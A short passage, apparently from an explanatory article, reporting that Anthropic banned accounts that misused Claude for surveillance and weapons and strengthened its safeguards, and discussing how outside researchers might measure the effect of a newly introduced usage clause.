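After finding misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Those cases came before the new clause, which has been in force for just over three weeks. An outside team could measure the clause's effect by following a known group of paid accounts, as Tang and colleagues did, but it would also need to know which of them had been writing with Claude.
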